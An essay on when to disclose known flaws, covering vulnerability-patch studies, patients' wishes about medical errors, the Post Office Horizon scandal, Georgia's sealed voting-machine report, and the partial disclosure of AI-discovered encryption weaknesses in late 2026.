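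Suppose that a maker working in private has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the patch each day. Customers would then wait 100 days on average. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, they would wait 40 days. The actual time saved varies, because makers also repaired severe flaws faster, and open-source makers were faster than the rest. Some of the difference may arise because flaws that outsiders find easily become public early and might also be easier to repair.

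When a flaw is published, attackers learn about it too. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched security records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that were attacked before they were announced. Nobody had previously known this about 11 of them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the announcement, and afterward the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

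Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these numbers. Secrecy left some people under attack for ten months without warning, but not many, because attackers tend to save a secret method for chosen targets. Publicity gave the method to everyone. However, the researchers counted attacks whether or not they succeeded, and an attack on a patched computer achieves nothing. They could also study only flaws that somebody had exploited, and nobody knows how many others stayed secret and harmless until the maker repaired them.

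These findings come from a period when both attacks and patches were slower. Mandiant, a security company, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, but 5 days in 2023. Landolt and colleagues reported that by 2026, attackers could turn a patch into an attack in hours. Patches also reach users faster, since many phones and web browsers now install them automatically. Someone with an up-to-date phone therefore loses little when its maker announces a flaw. A hospital that must test every update on its own equipment before installing it may be exposed for weeks, and it would gain much more from a private warning before the public announcement.

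### What people say they want to know

For a study published in 2003, Thomas Gallagher and his colleagues held 13 discussion groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors about what patients want after a medical error. The patients wanted to be told about every error that had harmed them. They wanted an apology and an explanation of what had happened, why, what the doctors would do about the consequences, and how the hospital would prevent it from happening again. They were more divided about near misses, errors that could have harmed them but did not.

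The doctors agreed that patients should hear about harmful errors, but said they chose their words carefully. They often described the injury without saying that a mistake had caused it, and some avoided apologising because they feared a lawsuit. A patient could leave believing she had simply been unlucky, so doctors who thought they favoured disclosure were giving vague reassurance instead. Discussion groups of this size cannot show how common the practice is, but they help explain how a hospital and its patients could disagree about whether anyone had told the truth.

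Other research seems to point the opposite way. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero (2017) asked about 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about future events. The unpleasant ones included when they would die, what would kill their partner, and whether their marriage would end in divorce. For each of these, between 85 and 90 per cent preferred not to know. Between 40 and 70 per cent also preferred not to know good news, such as the sex of an unborn child or what they were getting for Christmas. Only 1 per cent wanted to know everything.

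The answers were hypothetical because nobody can offer this kind of foreknowledge, but people make similar choices when the information exists. Huntington's is an incurable brain disease, and the child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show whether they have, but Baig and colleagues (2016) estimated that only about 17 per cent of people in this position in the United Kingdom had taken the test.

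Patients want to hear about errors partly because they can usually act on the information, by taking a test, asking for treatment, claiming compensation or finding another surgeon. The people in Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's survey could do nothing to prevent the death or the divorce. But that doesn't fully explain the difference. Someone who knew when she would die could plan her savings and her will much better, yet most people still didn't want to know. Patients in Seattle could do little except take a test that was almost certain to be negative, and they overwhelmingly wanted the letter.

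The other difference is that somebody already knows about a medical error and may be responsible for it. If the patient is never told, she goes on trusting the people who are hiding it, and they escape the consequences. Nobody is hiding the date of a future divorce, so declining to know it gives no one an unfair advantage. The people asked about their future could also choose for themselves not to know, while the Seattle patients were judging whether a hospital should make that choice for them. A person can consistently want her doctors to admit their mistakes and not want to know when she will die.

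The two wishes can still conflict in one patient. Suppose a hospital finds that it misread a scan two years ago and missed a tumour that is now untreatable, though the patient feels well. Gallagher's patients said they wanted to be told about this kind of error, but the prognosis is close to what most people in Germany and Spain said they would rather not know. The doctor can hardly explain the error without revealing the prognosis.

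## Two flaws kept from the people affected: Horizon and Georgia's voting machines

Unlike the hospitals that wrote to patients about dirty equipment, the British Post Office and its supplier Fujitsu hid a flaw in the Horizon computer system from the people who ran post office branches. Meanwhile, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them based on the system's figures.

### Losses that never happened

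Postmasters, who run most branches, are usually self-employed and work under a contract with the Post Office. From September 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system Fujitsu built to replace paper accounts. Every four or five weeks, a postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared the result with Horizon's figures. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally assumed that money had gone missing and demanded it from the postmaster. Some paid with savings or loans. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong to keep the branch open, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

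Sometimes the missing money had never existed. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) describes several ways this happened. Sir Peter Fraser heard the case in the High Court, where about 555 claimants, most of them former postmasters, sued the Post Office. In June 2004, one postmaster moved cash and stock between two parts of his branch's records, and Horizon counted the arrival twice, leaving a discrepancy of £22,290. At Dalmellington, a postmaster transferred £8,000 to a small branch that she also ran. Horizon recorded the arrival four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. She could see both ends of the transfer, so the error was easy to spot. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 incidents of this kind at 88 branches since 2010.

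These numbers are small for a system that handled about 6 million transactions a day (Fraser, *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)*, 2019). But in a system of that size, even a very rare fault can ruin several people a year. Its rarity also made those people harder to believe, since most postmasters had no such trouble.

### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false gains and losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Postmasters began to complain almost at once, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

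Keeping up that fiction involved denials as well as silence. In February 2006 a Fujitsu support worker wrote that the Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, had been around for years. That same year, Fraser records, the support service told at least one postmaster whose branch had the symptoms that it could not find any problem. In January 2019 the Post Office's solicitors still wrote that the bug had affected only one branch, although Fujitsu had a list of 30. Many postmasters have since testified that the helpline told them nobody else was having such trouble, so they suspected their staff, their families or themselves.

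According to Computer Weekly, a postmaster named Kelly, who had a computer science degree, investigated a shortfall in 2006 and reported a bug. The Post Office did not alert the other branches, and it prosecuted 51 postmasters that year.

### The meeting in 2010

The best record of the reasons for silence comes from a meeting of Fujitsu and Post Office staff in autumn 2010 about a bug in Horizon Online, which had replaced the original version that year. If a postmaster's count differed from Horizon's figure, the system offered to move the difference to a holding account. If the postmaster pressed "cancel" and carried on in the same session, the difference vanished and the branch's accounts seemed to balance, but the Post Office's central accounts still showed the money as missing or surplus. Fujitsu received an error code when this happened, but the branch did not.

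Fujitsu's *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes*, which the inquiry published in 2024, put the damage at about £20,000 across some 40 branches. Nobody had told those branches. Under "impact", the people at the meeting listed two problems with the accounts and three possible consequences of the bug becoming known. Branches could suffer "a loss of confidence in the Horizon System", the news might affect court cases in which postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures, and it could give branches "ammunition" to blame Horizon for later discrepancies.

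They considered three ways to correct the accounts:

1. Fujitsu could change the branch's figures remotely. This might lead to accusations of tampering, especially if nobody told the postmaster.
2. The Post Office could collect or refund the money in the usual way. It would have to explain why a branch with balanced books owed anything, and the explanation might reveal that Horizon could lose data.
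3. The Post Office could absorb the £20,000. The notes describe this as having "huge moral implications", because some branches were owed money.

The meeting recommended the second, and the Post Office corrected the accounts without announcing the bug. In a paper from the same weeks, *Correcting Accounts for "lost" Discrepancies*, the Fujitsu engineer Jenkins (2010) warned that restoring the discrepancies would need careful wording to avoid questions about the system's integrity. The number of affected branches later grew. In an internal Post Office email, *Receipts & Payments Issue*, Russell (2011) gives 62 and mentions that the legal and security teams had helped handle the problem.

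This bug mattered because it proved that Horizon could corrupt a branch's figures without the branch knowing, which the Post Office was denying in court. It did not cause most of the false accusations, because discrepancies are normally losses, and making one disappear usually made a postmaster's accounts look better. In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when she went to prison. Gareth Jenkins, who had attended the meeting, was the prosecution's expert witness, and her lawyers did not know about the bug. It could not have caused her shortfall, because she had used the older version of Horizon, but knowing about it might have made the jury less sure that computer records of this kind were reliable.

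In his 2019 evidence, a Fujitsu manager defended the secrecy by saying that dishonest postmasters might have used the bug to steal. That risk of misuse was a fair reason for a short time. But Fujitsu expected to install a repair everywhere by 21 October, and the people at the meeting did not believe that anyone was exploiting the bug on purpose. Once the repair was in place, the only remaining reasons concerned how postmasters and courts would react. Any confidence in Horizon that branches lost would have been unwarranted. Fraser called it "wholly wrong" to keep the bug hidden, whatever the motive.

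### How the silence ended

In July 2013 Second Sight, the accountants the Post Office had hired to look into complaints, mentioned the mismatch bug in a report. A barrister then warned the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence that autumn, but the barrister's advice stayed secret until 2020, while people it might have helped still had theft convictions.

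The postmasters' lawsuit forced the Post Office to disclose much of the rest. In 2016 their lawyers asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a collection of notes on Horizon's faults. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were irrelevant. In 2017 the Post Office argued that the log was outside its control and dealt with trivial matters. Its barrister gave the example of a printer that worked if you kicked it. Computer experts for both sides then read the log and found it highly relevant. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu had always given it a right to the log. In October 2019, after the trial, the Post Office handed over about 5,000 more entries.

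Fujitsu had supplied much of this false information, and Fraser thought the Post Office should have begun to doubt it. The Post Office's lawyers may have believed what they said. A large organisation can mislead people in this way without many deliberate liars, if the people speaking for it do not check their claims with those who know the facts. Fraser did not settle exactly who knew what, but he concluded that most of the defects put to Fujitsu's manager would never have come to light without the lawsuit.

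Even in 2019, the Post Office told Fraser that informing branches about two of the bugs would have been unnecessary and inappropriate. It said it had routinely corrected the affected accounts, and its expert argued that users gain nothing from technical details that do not concern them. This reasoning fails for Horizon, though it would be reasonable for most software bugs. A postmaster had to pay any shortfall that nobody traced, and could hardly ask for a search for bugs while the Post Office insisted there were none.

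The number of people convicted is uncertain. Computer Weekly counts 736 people the Post Office prosecuted between 2000 and 2015, and other authorities brought further cases. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, all but 50 to 60 of which ended in conviction. Thousands more people repaid losses that were not real. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports the inquiry's finding that 59 people contemplated suicide and 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

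In 2024, after a television drama had made the scandal famous, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions all at once. Ministers accepted that this might clear a few people who really had stolen, because years of unreliable evidence had left no quick way to tell them apart from the innocent.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that by 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87 per cent of the claims received. The scheme for people with convictions will close to new applications in July 2027. Nobody has yet faced trial. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that detectives had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution by late November 2026 and did not expect to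 have files ready for prosecutors before late 2027. The inquiry has not yet published its remaining volumes, which will deal with who knew what, because Williams must first let the people he criticises respond.

### A sealed report in Georgia

The US state of Georgia had a more respectable reason for secrecy about its voting machines. Since 2020, most people who vote in person there have used a touchscreen machine made by Dominion. It prints a paper ballot that shows the voter's choices in words and in a QR code. A scanner counts the votes from the code, which voters cannot read.

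A group of voters and campaigners had been suing Georgia since 2017 over the security of its elections. They wanted paper ballots that voters mark by hand. Judge Amy Totenberg let their expert, the University of Michigan computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, examine one of the new machines. He and a colleague, Drew Springall, spent twelve weeks studying it and filed their report on 1 July 2021.

Halderman and Springall had found weaknesses in almost every part of the machine that an attacker could reach. Someone alone with it for a few minutes could install software that changed votes. The most serious flaw let an attacker who got into a county's central election computer spread such software to every touchscreen in the county without touching the machines. The software could alter the QR code and leave the words correct, or alter both. They had no evidence that anyone had done this.

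Totenberg kept the report under seal, so only the lawyers and a few others could read it. Halderman wanted to give it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates repairs to such flaws, but he did not get permission until early 2022. In June of that year, eleven months after the report, CISA partially disclosed the flaws in a public advisory. It confirmed nine vulnerabilities in general terms and recommended precautions, including better physical security and checks of the paper ballots after each election. It also said there was no sign that anyone had used the flaws in an election.

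Dominion wrote new software, which federal officials certified in March 2023. Totenberg released the report that June with some details blacked out. By then Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had decided not to install the update until after the November 2024 presidential election. His office argued that updating tens of thousands of pieces of equipment would be a huge task, and that rushing the change before an election carried its own risks.

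### For and against the seal

The first argument for sealing the report was that people could misuse it. The report explained how to attack voting machines that Georgia was about to use again, and in July 2021 Dominion had no fix.

The second reason was public confidence. Donald Trump and his allies had spent months claiming that Dominion's machines stole the 2020 election, and election workers in Georgia had received death threats. Many people would see a respected scientist's report on how to change votes with those machines as proof. Some of Trump's supporters did treat it that way when it came out, though it didn't support their claim. Georgia had also counted all 5 million paper ballots by hand after the election, using the printed words rather than the QR codes, and confirmed that Joe Biden had won.

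That hand count rules out altered codes having changed the result. It is weaker evidence against software that altered the words too, but for that to go unnoticed, many voters would have had to miss the change on their own ballots. Halderman had found in an earlier mock election that voters usually do miss such changes. They reported only about 7 per cent of errors to a poll worker when nobody had prompted them to check. So an honest account would have reassured the public about 2020 considerably, but not completely.

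Halderman could point out that the seal delayed the repair. Unlike coordinated disclosure, it set no date for publication, and at first it kept the report from CISA as well as from criminals. More than a dozen other states used the same type of machine for at least some voters, and their officials could not learn what was wrong with it.

The seal may also have helped attackers more than election officials. In January 2021, people working with Trump's allies entered the election office in Coffee County, Georgia, copied its voting software and shared it with others. When this became widely known in 2022, possible attackers had the software, but most election officials did not have Halderman's analysis of it. In a study commissioned by Dominion, the research organisation MITRE had judged the attacks impractical, assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment, but local officials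 in Coffee County had let the visitors in.

Sealing the report also did little for confidence in the machines, since everyone who followed the lawsuit knew it existed. Raffensperger called for its release in January 2022, complaining that Halderman was criticising the machines based on a document the public could not read. Halderman complained that officials could dismiss his findings while he could not explain them under the seal.

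The benefit of sealing the report therefore depended on how the state used the time. Keeping it sealed for a few months while Dominion repaired the software would have been easy to defend. But Georgia voted without the repair in 2022 and again in 2024, by which time more than three years had passed since Halderman filed his report.

Nobody has found evidence of an attack in either election, and a record number of Georgians voted in 2024, so publication did not keep voters at home. Turnout is a poor measure of their trust, however, because both parties worked hard to bring people out. At a trial in January 2024, Halderman showed Judge Totenberg that he could take over a machine with little more than a pen, which he used to reach its power button. She dismissed the case in March 2025. She had serious concerns about the system, but ruled that the people suing had not shown the kind of personal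 injury that American courts require. The state legislature had voted in 2024 to stop counting votes from QR codes starting in July 2026, but did not at first fund the change.

### What users could have done

A postmaster who knew about Horizon's bugs could have refused to pay a shortfall, kept a separate paper record, or asked a court to order a search of Fujitsu's files. Juries would have had a reason to doubt the evidence. Georgia's voters could do less. They could check the printed words on their ballots, but that would not reveal an altered QR code. They could also vote by post on a ballot marked by hand. Neither would protect them if other people's votes were altered. County and state officials were better placed to act, and a confidential warning could have reached them without informing the public.

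The Post Office and Fujitsu benefited from keeping quiet about Horizon's flaws. The Post Office went on collecting debts and winning convictions, and Fujitsu kept its reputation and a very large contract. Postmasters gained nothing, not even comfort, since those with false shortfalls were already frightened. Georgia's secrecy helped voters somewhat if it kept an attacker from learning how to exploit the machines, but it also spared Dominion and the state some embarrassment.

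The two cases also differ in who decided whether to disclose the flaw. The Post Office controlled the information and was also the creditor, investigator and prosecutor, which gave it an unusually strong motive to overestimate the dangers of telling the truth. The affair has become a standard argument for a legal duty of candour on British officials. In Georgia, a judge with no stake in the machines heard both sides, and she could review the seal as circumstances changed, which she eventually did. But her control over the document did not give her control over the repair. Publication put pressure on Dominion, which produced an update, but Georgia declined to install it, and the voters who bore the risk could not choose another supplier.

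The harms in the two cases are hard to compare. Horizon's is enormous and well documented, though the bugs would have caused some of it even if the Post Office had been honest. In Georgia, the known harm is a delayed repair and some extra suspicion. It would have been much greater if someone had altered the votes in 2022 or 2024, even though the decision to wait would have been the same.

### Concealments that nobody discovers

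We know about Horizon because hiding its flaws ended in disaster, so we can't conclude from it that hiding a flaw usually does. Successful concealments leave no inquiry report, and harmful ones are probably more likely to come out, because victims complain and lawyers look for documents.

Suppose that organisations conceal 100 flaws, of which 10 do serious harm and 90 do none. If nine of the harmful flaws and nine of the harmless ones become public, half of the known cases will involve serious harm, although only a tenth of all cases do. The same bias affects the claim that the truth always comes out, because people can only cite concealments that were discovered.

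Some of the missing cases are harmful, though. People who do not know that a system is flawed may never connect it with their own losses. In mid-2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress, and by September 2026 the schemes had paid more than 14,000 people. Many of the later claimants had presumably lost money years earlier. If the lawsuit had failed, their losses would still look like bad bookkeeping. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into software that branches had used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, dates from 1992 and was probably faulty too.

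Better evidence would have to come from searches that do not begin with a victim. Bilge and Dumitraș's search for unnoticed attacks on software was one example. Halderman's examination was similar in that he tested a machine nobody had caught miscounting. Regulators could inspect a random sample of hospitals or companies for flaws that managers knew about and had not reported. Until somebody does this on a large scale, nobody can say what share of concealed flaws stay hidden, or how much harm they do.

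## A flaw announced without its details: the encryption warnings of late 2026

The Post Office told postmasters that Horizon had no serious faults. By contrast, in December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption people use every day, without saying which encryption or how weak it was. Two days earlier one of those companies, Anthropic, had published full details of a separate discovery about encryption, and many people confused the two.

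### The rumours

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that strangers may be monitoring. They do this with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, would fail against a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

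Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, dates the start of the affair to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Two days later he wrote that a theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). By then people were speculating that modern encryption was finished.

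Some attempts at discretion made things worse. On 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the website of a new expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). He then said the post was not an announcement, but the panel's name suggested that there had been an incident. Knodel (2026) remarks in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took a sign of orderly preparation as evidence of catastrophe.

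The same day, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's upcoming paper. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text that lets someone prove later that they knew the text without revealing it now. Nobody can work backwards from a hash, but anyone can guess a text, hash it and check for a match. Adding random characters to the text before hashing it prevents this. Hoskinson had not added any, and by 7.10 the next morning somebody had found the title.

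### The lattice papers

On the evening of 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The papers report results that unreleased versions of its AI model Claude had found. The main result is a way for a quantum computer to attack some of the problems behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This method is faster than earlier ones only when the problems are much larger than those people use.

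An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a new one needs a billion times *n*³. At size 30, the old method takes about a billion steps and the new one takes 27 trillion. At size 60, the old method takes more than a billion billion steps and the new one takes only 216 trillion. The new method is a great advance in theory, but it doesn't help an attacker break a system that only uses problems of size 30.

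ML-KEM and ML-DSA are in that position. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that they become more secure by using more components, while each component's size stays at 256. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but left open whether any improvement would matter in practice. It advised continuing to adopt the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace one method with another.

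Anthropic gave the results to several of the panel's members on 16 November but kept them from the public for two weeks. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called this a failed attempt at responsible disclosure that had caused unnecessary panic. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, tried to calm people on the Monday by posting that the result did not affect bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Kobeissi later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me".

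Glazer is right that there was hardly any misuse to prevent, since nobody could have used the method. But the two weeks gave outside experts time to check whether the method threatened anything real, and an announcement without their verdict would also have been frightening. It is harder to see why Anthropic stayed silent once the rumours had begun. It could have confirmed that a theoretical paper was coming, which would not have helped an attacker.

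Publishing the lattice papers in full settled the question about them within hours. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency company, called them a "nothingburger". NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported on 1 December that the fears of the previous days had proved unfounded.

This was partly premature, because there was a second discovery. Anthropic said on 30 November that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. That was true of those results, but it led many readers to conclude wrongly that the AI companies had found nothing that mattered, whether or not Anthropic intended this. Anthropic almost certainly knew about the other weaknesses, since the government announced them less than two days later.

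### The warning of 2 December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and spies on foreign ones, said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. It called them, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a second statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) describe both statements in *Feds*. A US official confirmed that the warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

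That night nine technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's call to move to post-quantum encryption. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, added his own message, quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said it was not yet possible to give all the details. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then fell back on telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack did not find very clear.

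On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in a joint statement that OpenAI published. They said each had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed and a small code fix cannot remove them. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

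This last point would have been useful three days earlier. Anyone who thought the NSA was warning about lattices had a reason to distrust ML-KEM and ML-DSA and to delay adopting them. They would then have kept using older methods, some of which were weaker than people had thought. Readers of the NSA's guidance could work out that the warning wasn't about lattices, because the agency still recommended lattice-based standards, and on 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them. But most people don't read technical guidance, and a single sentence would have told them this without helping an attacker.

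### What "weakened" means

No official has said publicly which algorithms are affected or how much easier they have become to break. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit an algorithm loses halves the work of breaking it. Many modern systems aim for 128 bits. A "weakened" algorithm that had lost ten of them would be about a thousand times easier to break, but still far beyond the reach of any computer. One that had lost fifty would be about a million billion times easier to break, and a rich government might manage it, so its users would need to act quickly.

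Some of the harm may also be delayed. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a spy recorded a hospital's traffic in 2025 and learns to decrypt it in 2032, an upgrade in 2027 will protect only what the hospital sends afterwards. This is a strong argument for having warned people before the details were safe to publish, because each month of delay adds to the data that an upgrade cannot protect.

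Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two American statements are compatible because they concern different questions. Nobody is about to break well-built encryption everywhere, but someone choosing how to protect a secret for twenty years has to think about what attackers will be able to do by then.

### What users can do

The British prime minister's office advised the public to keep devices up to date and said that banks, phone makers and browser companies would make the changes (CNA, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts (CNA, *Britain urges firms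 to take action on AI encryption threat*).

Organisations have much more to do. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's instructions, which begin with giving priority to adopting the NSA's approved algorithms and then finding out where each system uses encryption. Engineers must also replace the old methods, starting with those in equipment that may be impossible to update after purchase. The NSA wrote these instructions for military and intelligence networks, but a hospital or a bank would face much the same work. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the agency's advice to isolate and watch systems that cannot be repaired at once.

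Users can therefore act on the warning even though the flaw's details are secret, because one remedy deals with it whichever of the older methods is weak. This makes the partial disclosure easier to defend than a hospital letter that mentions an unspecified problem with a patient's treatment. But the remedy is slow, and an organisation with thousands of systems has to decide which to upgrade first. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the deadlines the US government had set for its own agencies in June, and ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* gives the British ones.

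| Whose systems | What should happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | All their own systems upgraded, critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| US agencies, most important systems | New methods of agreeing keys | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | New digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies, remaining systems | Upgrade complete | 2035 |
| British organisations | Inventory and first plan | 2028 |
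| British organisations | Highest-priority upgrades | 2031 |
| British organisations | Upgrade complete | 2035 |

Anyone trying to judge the danger will notice that OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own upgrade forward by several years. Yet the NCSC, which knew enough to call the discovery "valid", kept its dates. Whitehouse said that they were sufficient to manage the risk, but that organisations able to move faster should. The difference may reflect ability more than alarm, since an AI company with thousands of engineers can replace its encryption far more quickly than a health service can. NIST has promised an earlier retirement date for the older methods but has not said when. Kemi Badenoch, leader of the British opposition, said the 2031 target was "too long" (LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*).

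### Who chose what to reveal

The companies that discovered the weaknesses say they promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They have not said who made the final decision, or whether either side wanted to publish more. At least one other company, Cloudflare, received a briefing before the public knew what the warning was about. Two members of Congress had to request a classified session with the companies and officials, which they did on 30 November, hours before the lattice papers came out.

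The government reportedly tried to influence the research as well as the publicity. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography work, and the agency did not immediately respond to questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises German and British reports, describes a milder version in which the agency wanted the companies to leave the research to small teams that would coordinate with it.

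Axios added Google to the list. A Turkish summary of its story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, says the three companies told officials they could not yet break existing encryption but might be close to doing so with enough computing power. It is not known which of them agreed to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests the two companies have continued at least some of that research.

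Each of these holders has its own interests. The NSA could use a secret weakness to read foreign messages, which is a reason to question its advice on what to publish, although it did urge everyone to move to stronger encryption. AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, and a dramatic warning without details is hard to check. Nobody has shown that such motives affected the decision, but the public cannot rule them out. CIRG published an assessment of the lattice papers, but neither it nor any other independent panel has published one of the withheld findings.

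### The reasons for holding back

OpenAI and Anthropic are not publishing their methods, and most of the reasons they give concern harm from misuse. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and strengthened safeguards to stop people from using the models to develop similar attacks. Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because publishing them would help attackers immediately, while most organisations will need years to upgrade.

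Naming an affected algorithm is less dangerous than publishing a method of attack, but it is still what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it shows attackers where to look. If the companies also said how severe the flaw was, attackers could judge whether searching for it was worth the money. The companies also decline to say exactly when they made the discoveries. An adversary might use the dates to judge how fast American models are improving, but the dates would also show how long users had gone without a warning.

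Concern about harm from the public's reaction shows more in officials' wording than in their stated reasons for withholding the details. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that people should be concerned "but not be alarmed", and the NCSC recommended a "measured approach" for most users. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports Axios's view that governments and companies must now work out how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who would misuse AI. Fear of panic is a poor reason to hide which algorithm is weak, since naming it would reassure everyone who uses a different one.

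Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes roughly this objection. A blockchain is a public record of payments that many computers maintain together, and Ethereum's depends on elliptic curves. In posts that The Block reported on 6 December, Buterin asked the AI companies to disclose "the target and severity" of the attacks they know about, so that the right systems could upgrade with less needless panic. He did not ask for the methods. Until Ethereum moves away from elliptic curves, he wrote, its safety depends on trusting that the companies are not hiding attacks.

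The objection is strongest for systems like Ethereum, which cannot simply install an update from a supplier. Its developers have to redesign how thousands of independent computers reach agreement, and the Ethereum Foundation has said it will do this even if that sets back other projects. Much of the hurry will have been unnecessary if Ethereum's curves are barely affected, though it may need to move faster still if they are badly affected.

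A private warning to the developers would not fully solve the problem. Coordinated disclosure relies on developers being able to work in secret, but Ethereum's developers work in public, and a sudden change of plan would reveal the secret. Anyone warned privately that a currency was in danger could also sell it before other owners knew, much as the informed trader in Hirshleifer's example profits from what others don't know.

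The best reply to Buterin is that even a short head start over attackers matters when the systems at risk include banks and governments. Withholding the name of the flawed system adds less to that head start if attackers can guess it. Buterin had heard from well-connected people that the problem was in elliptic curves. If they are right, hostile governments have probably heard it too, and withholding the name mainly prevents honest users from getting confirmation. If they are wrong, some users are rushing to protect the wrong thing. In either case, it is still valuable to keep the method of attack secret after hiding the name has lost much of its purpose.

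### Guessing from hints

Without the details, people speculated from whatever evidence they could find. On 2 December the investor Nic Carter suggested, in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), that either a laboratory had found a better way to attack the older methods with ordinary computers or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. The statement of 5 December ruled out the second explanation but did not confirm the first. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This too looked like a clue, though both had good reasons to retire the curve eventually because of quantum computers.

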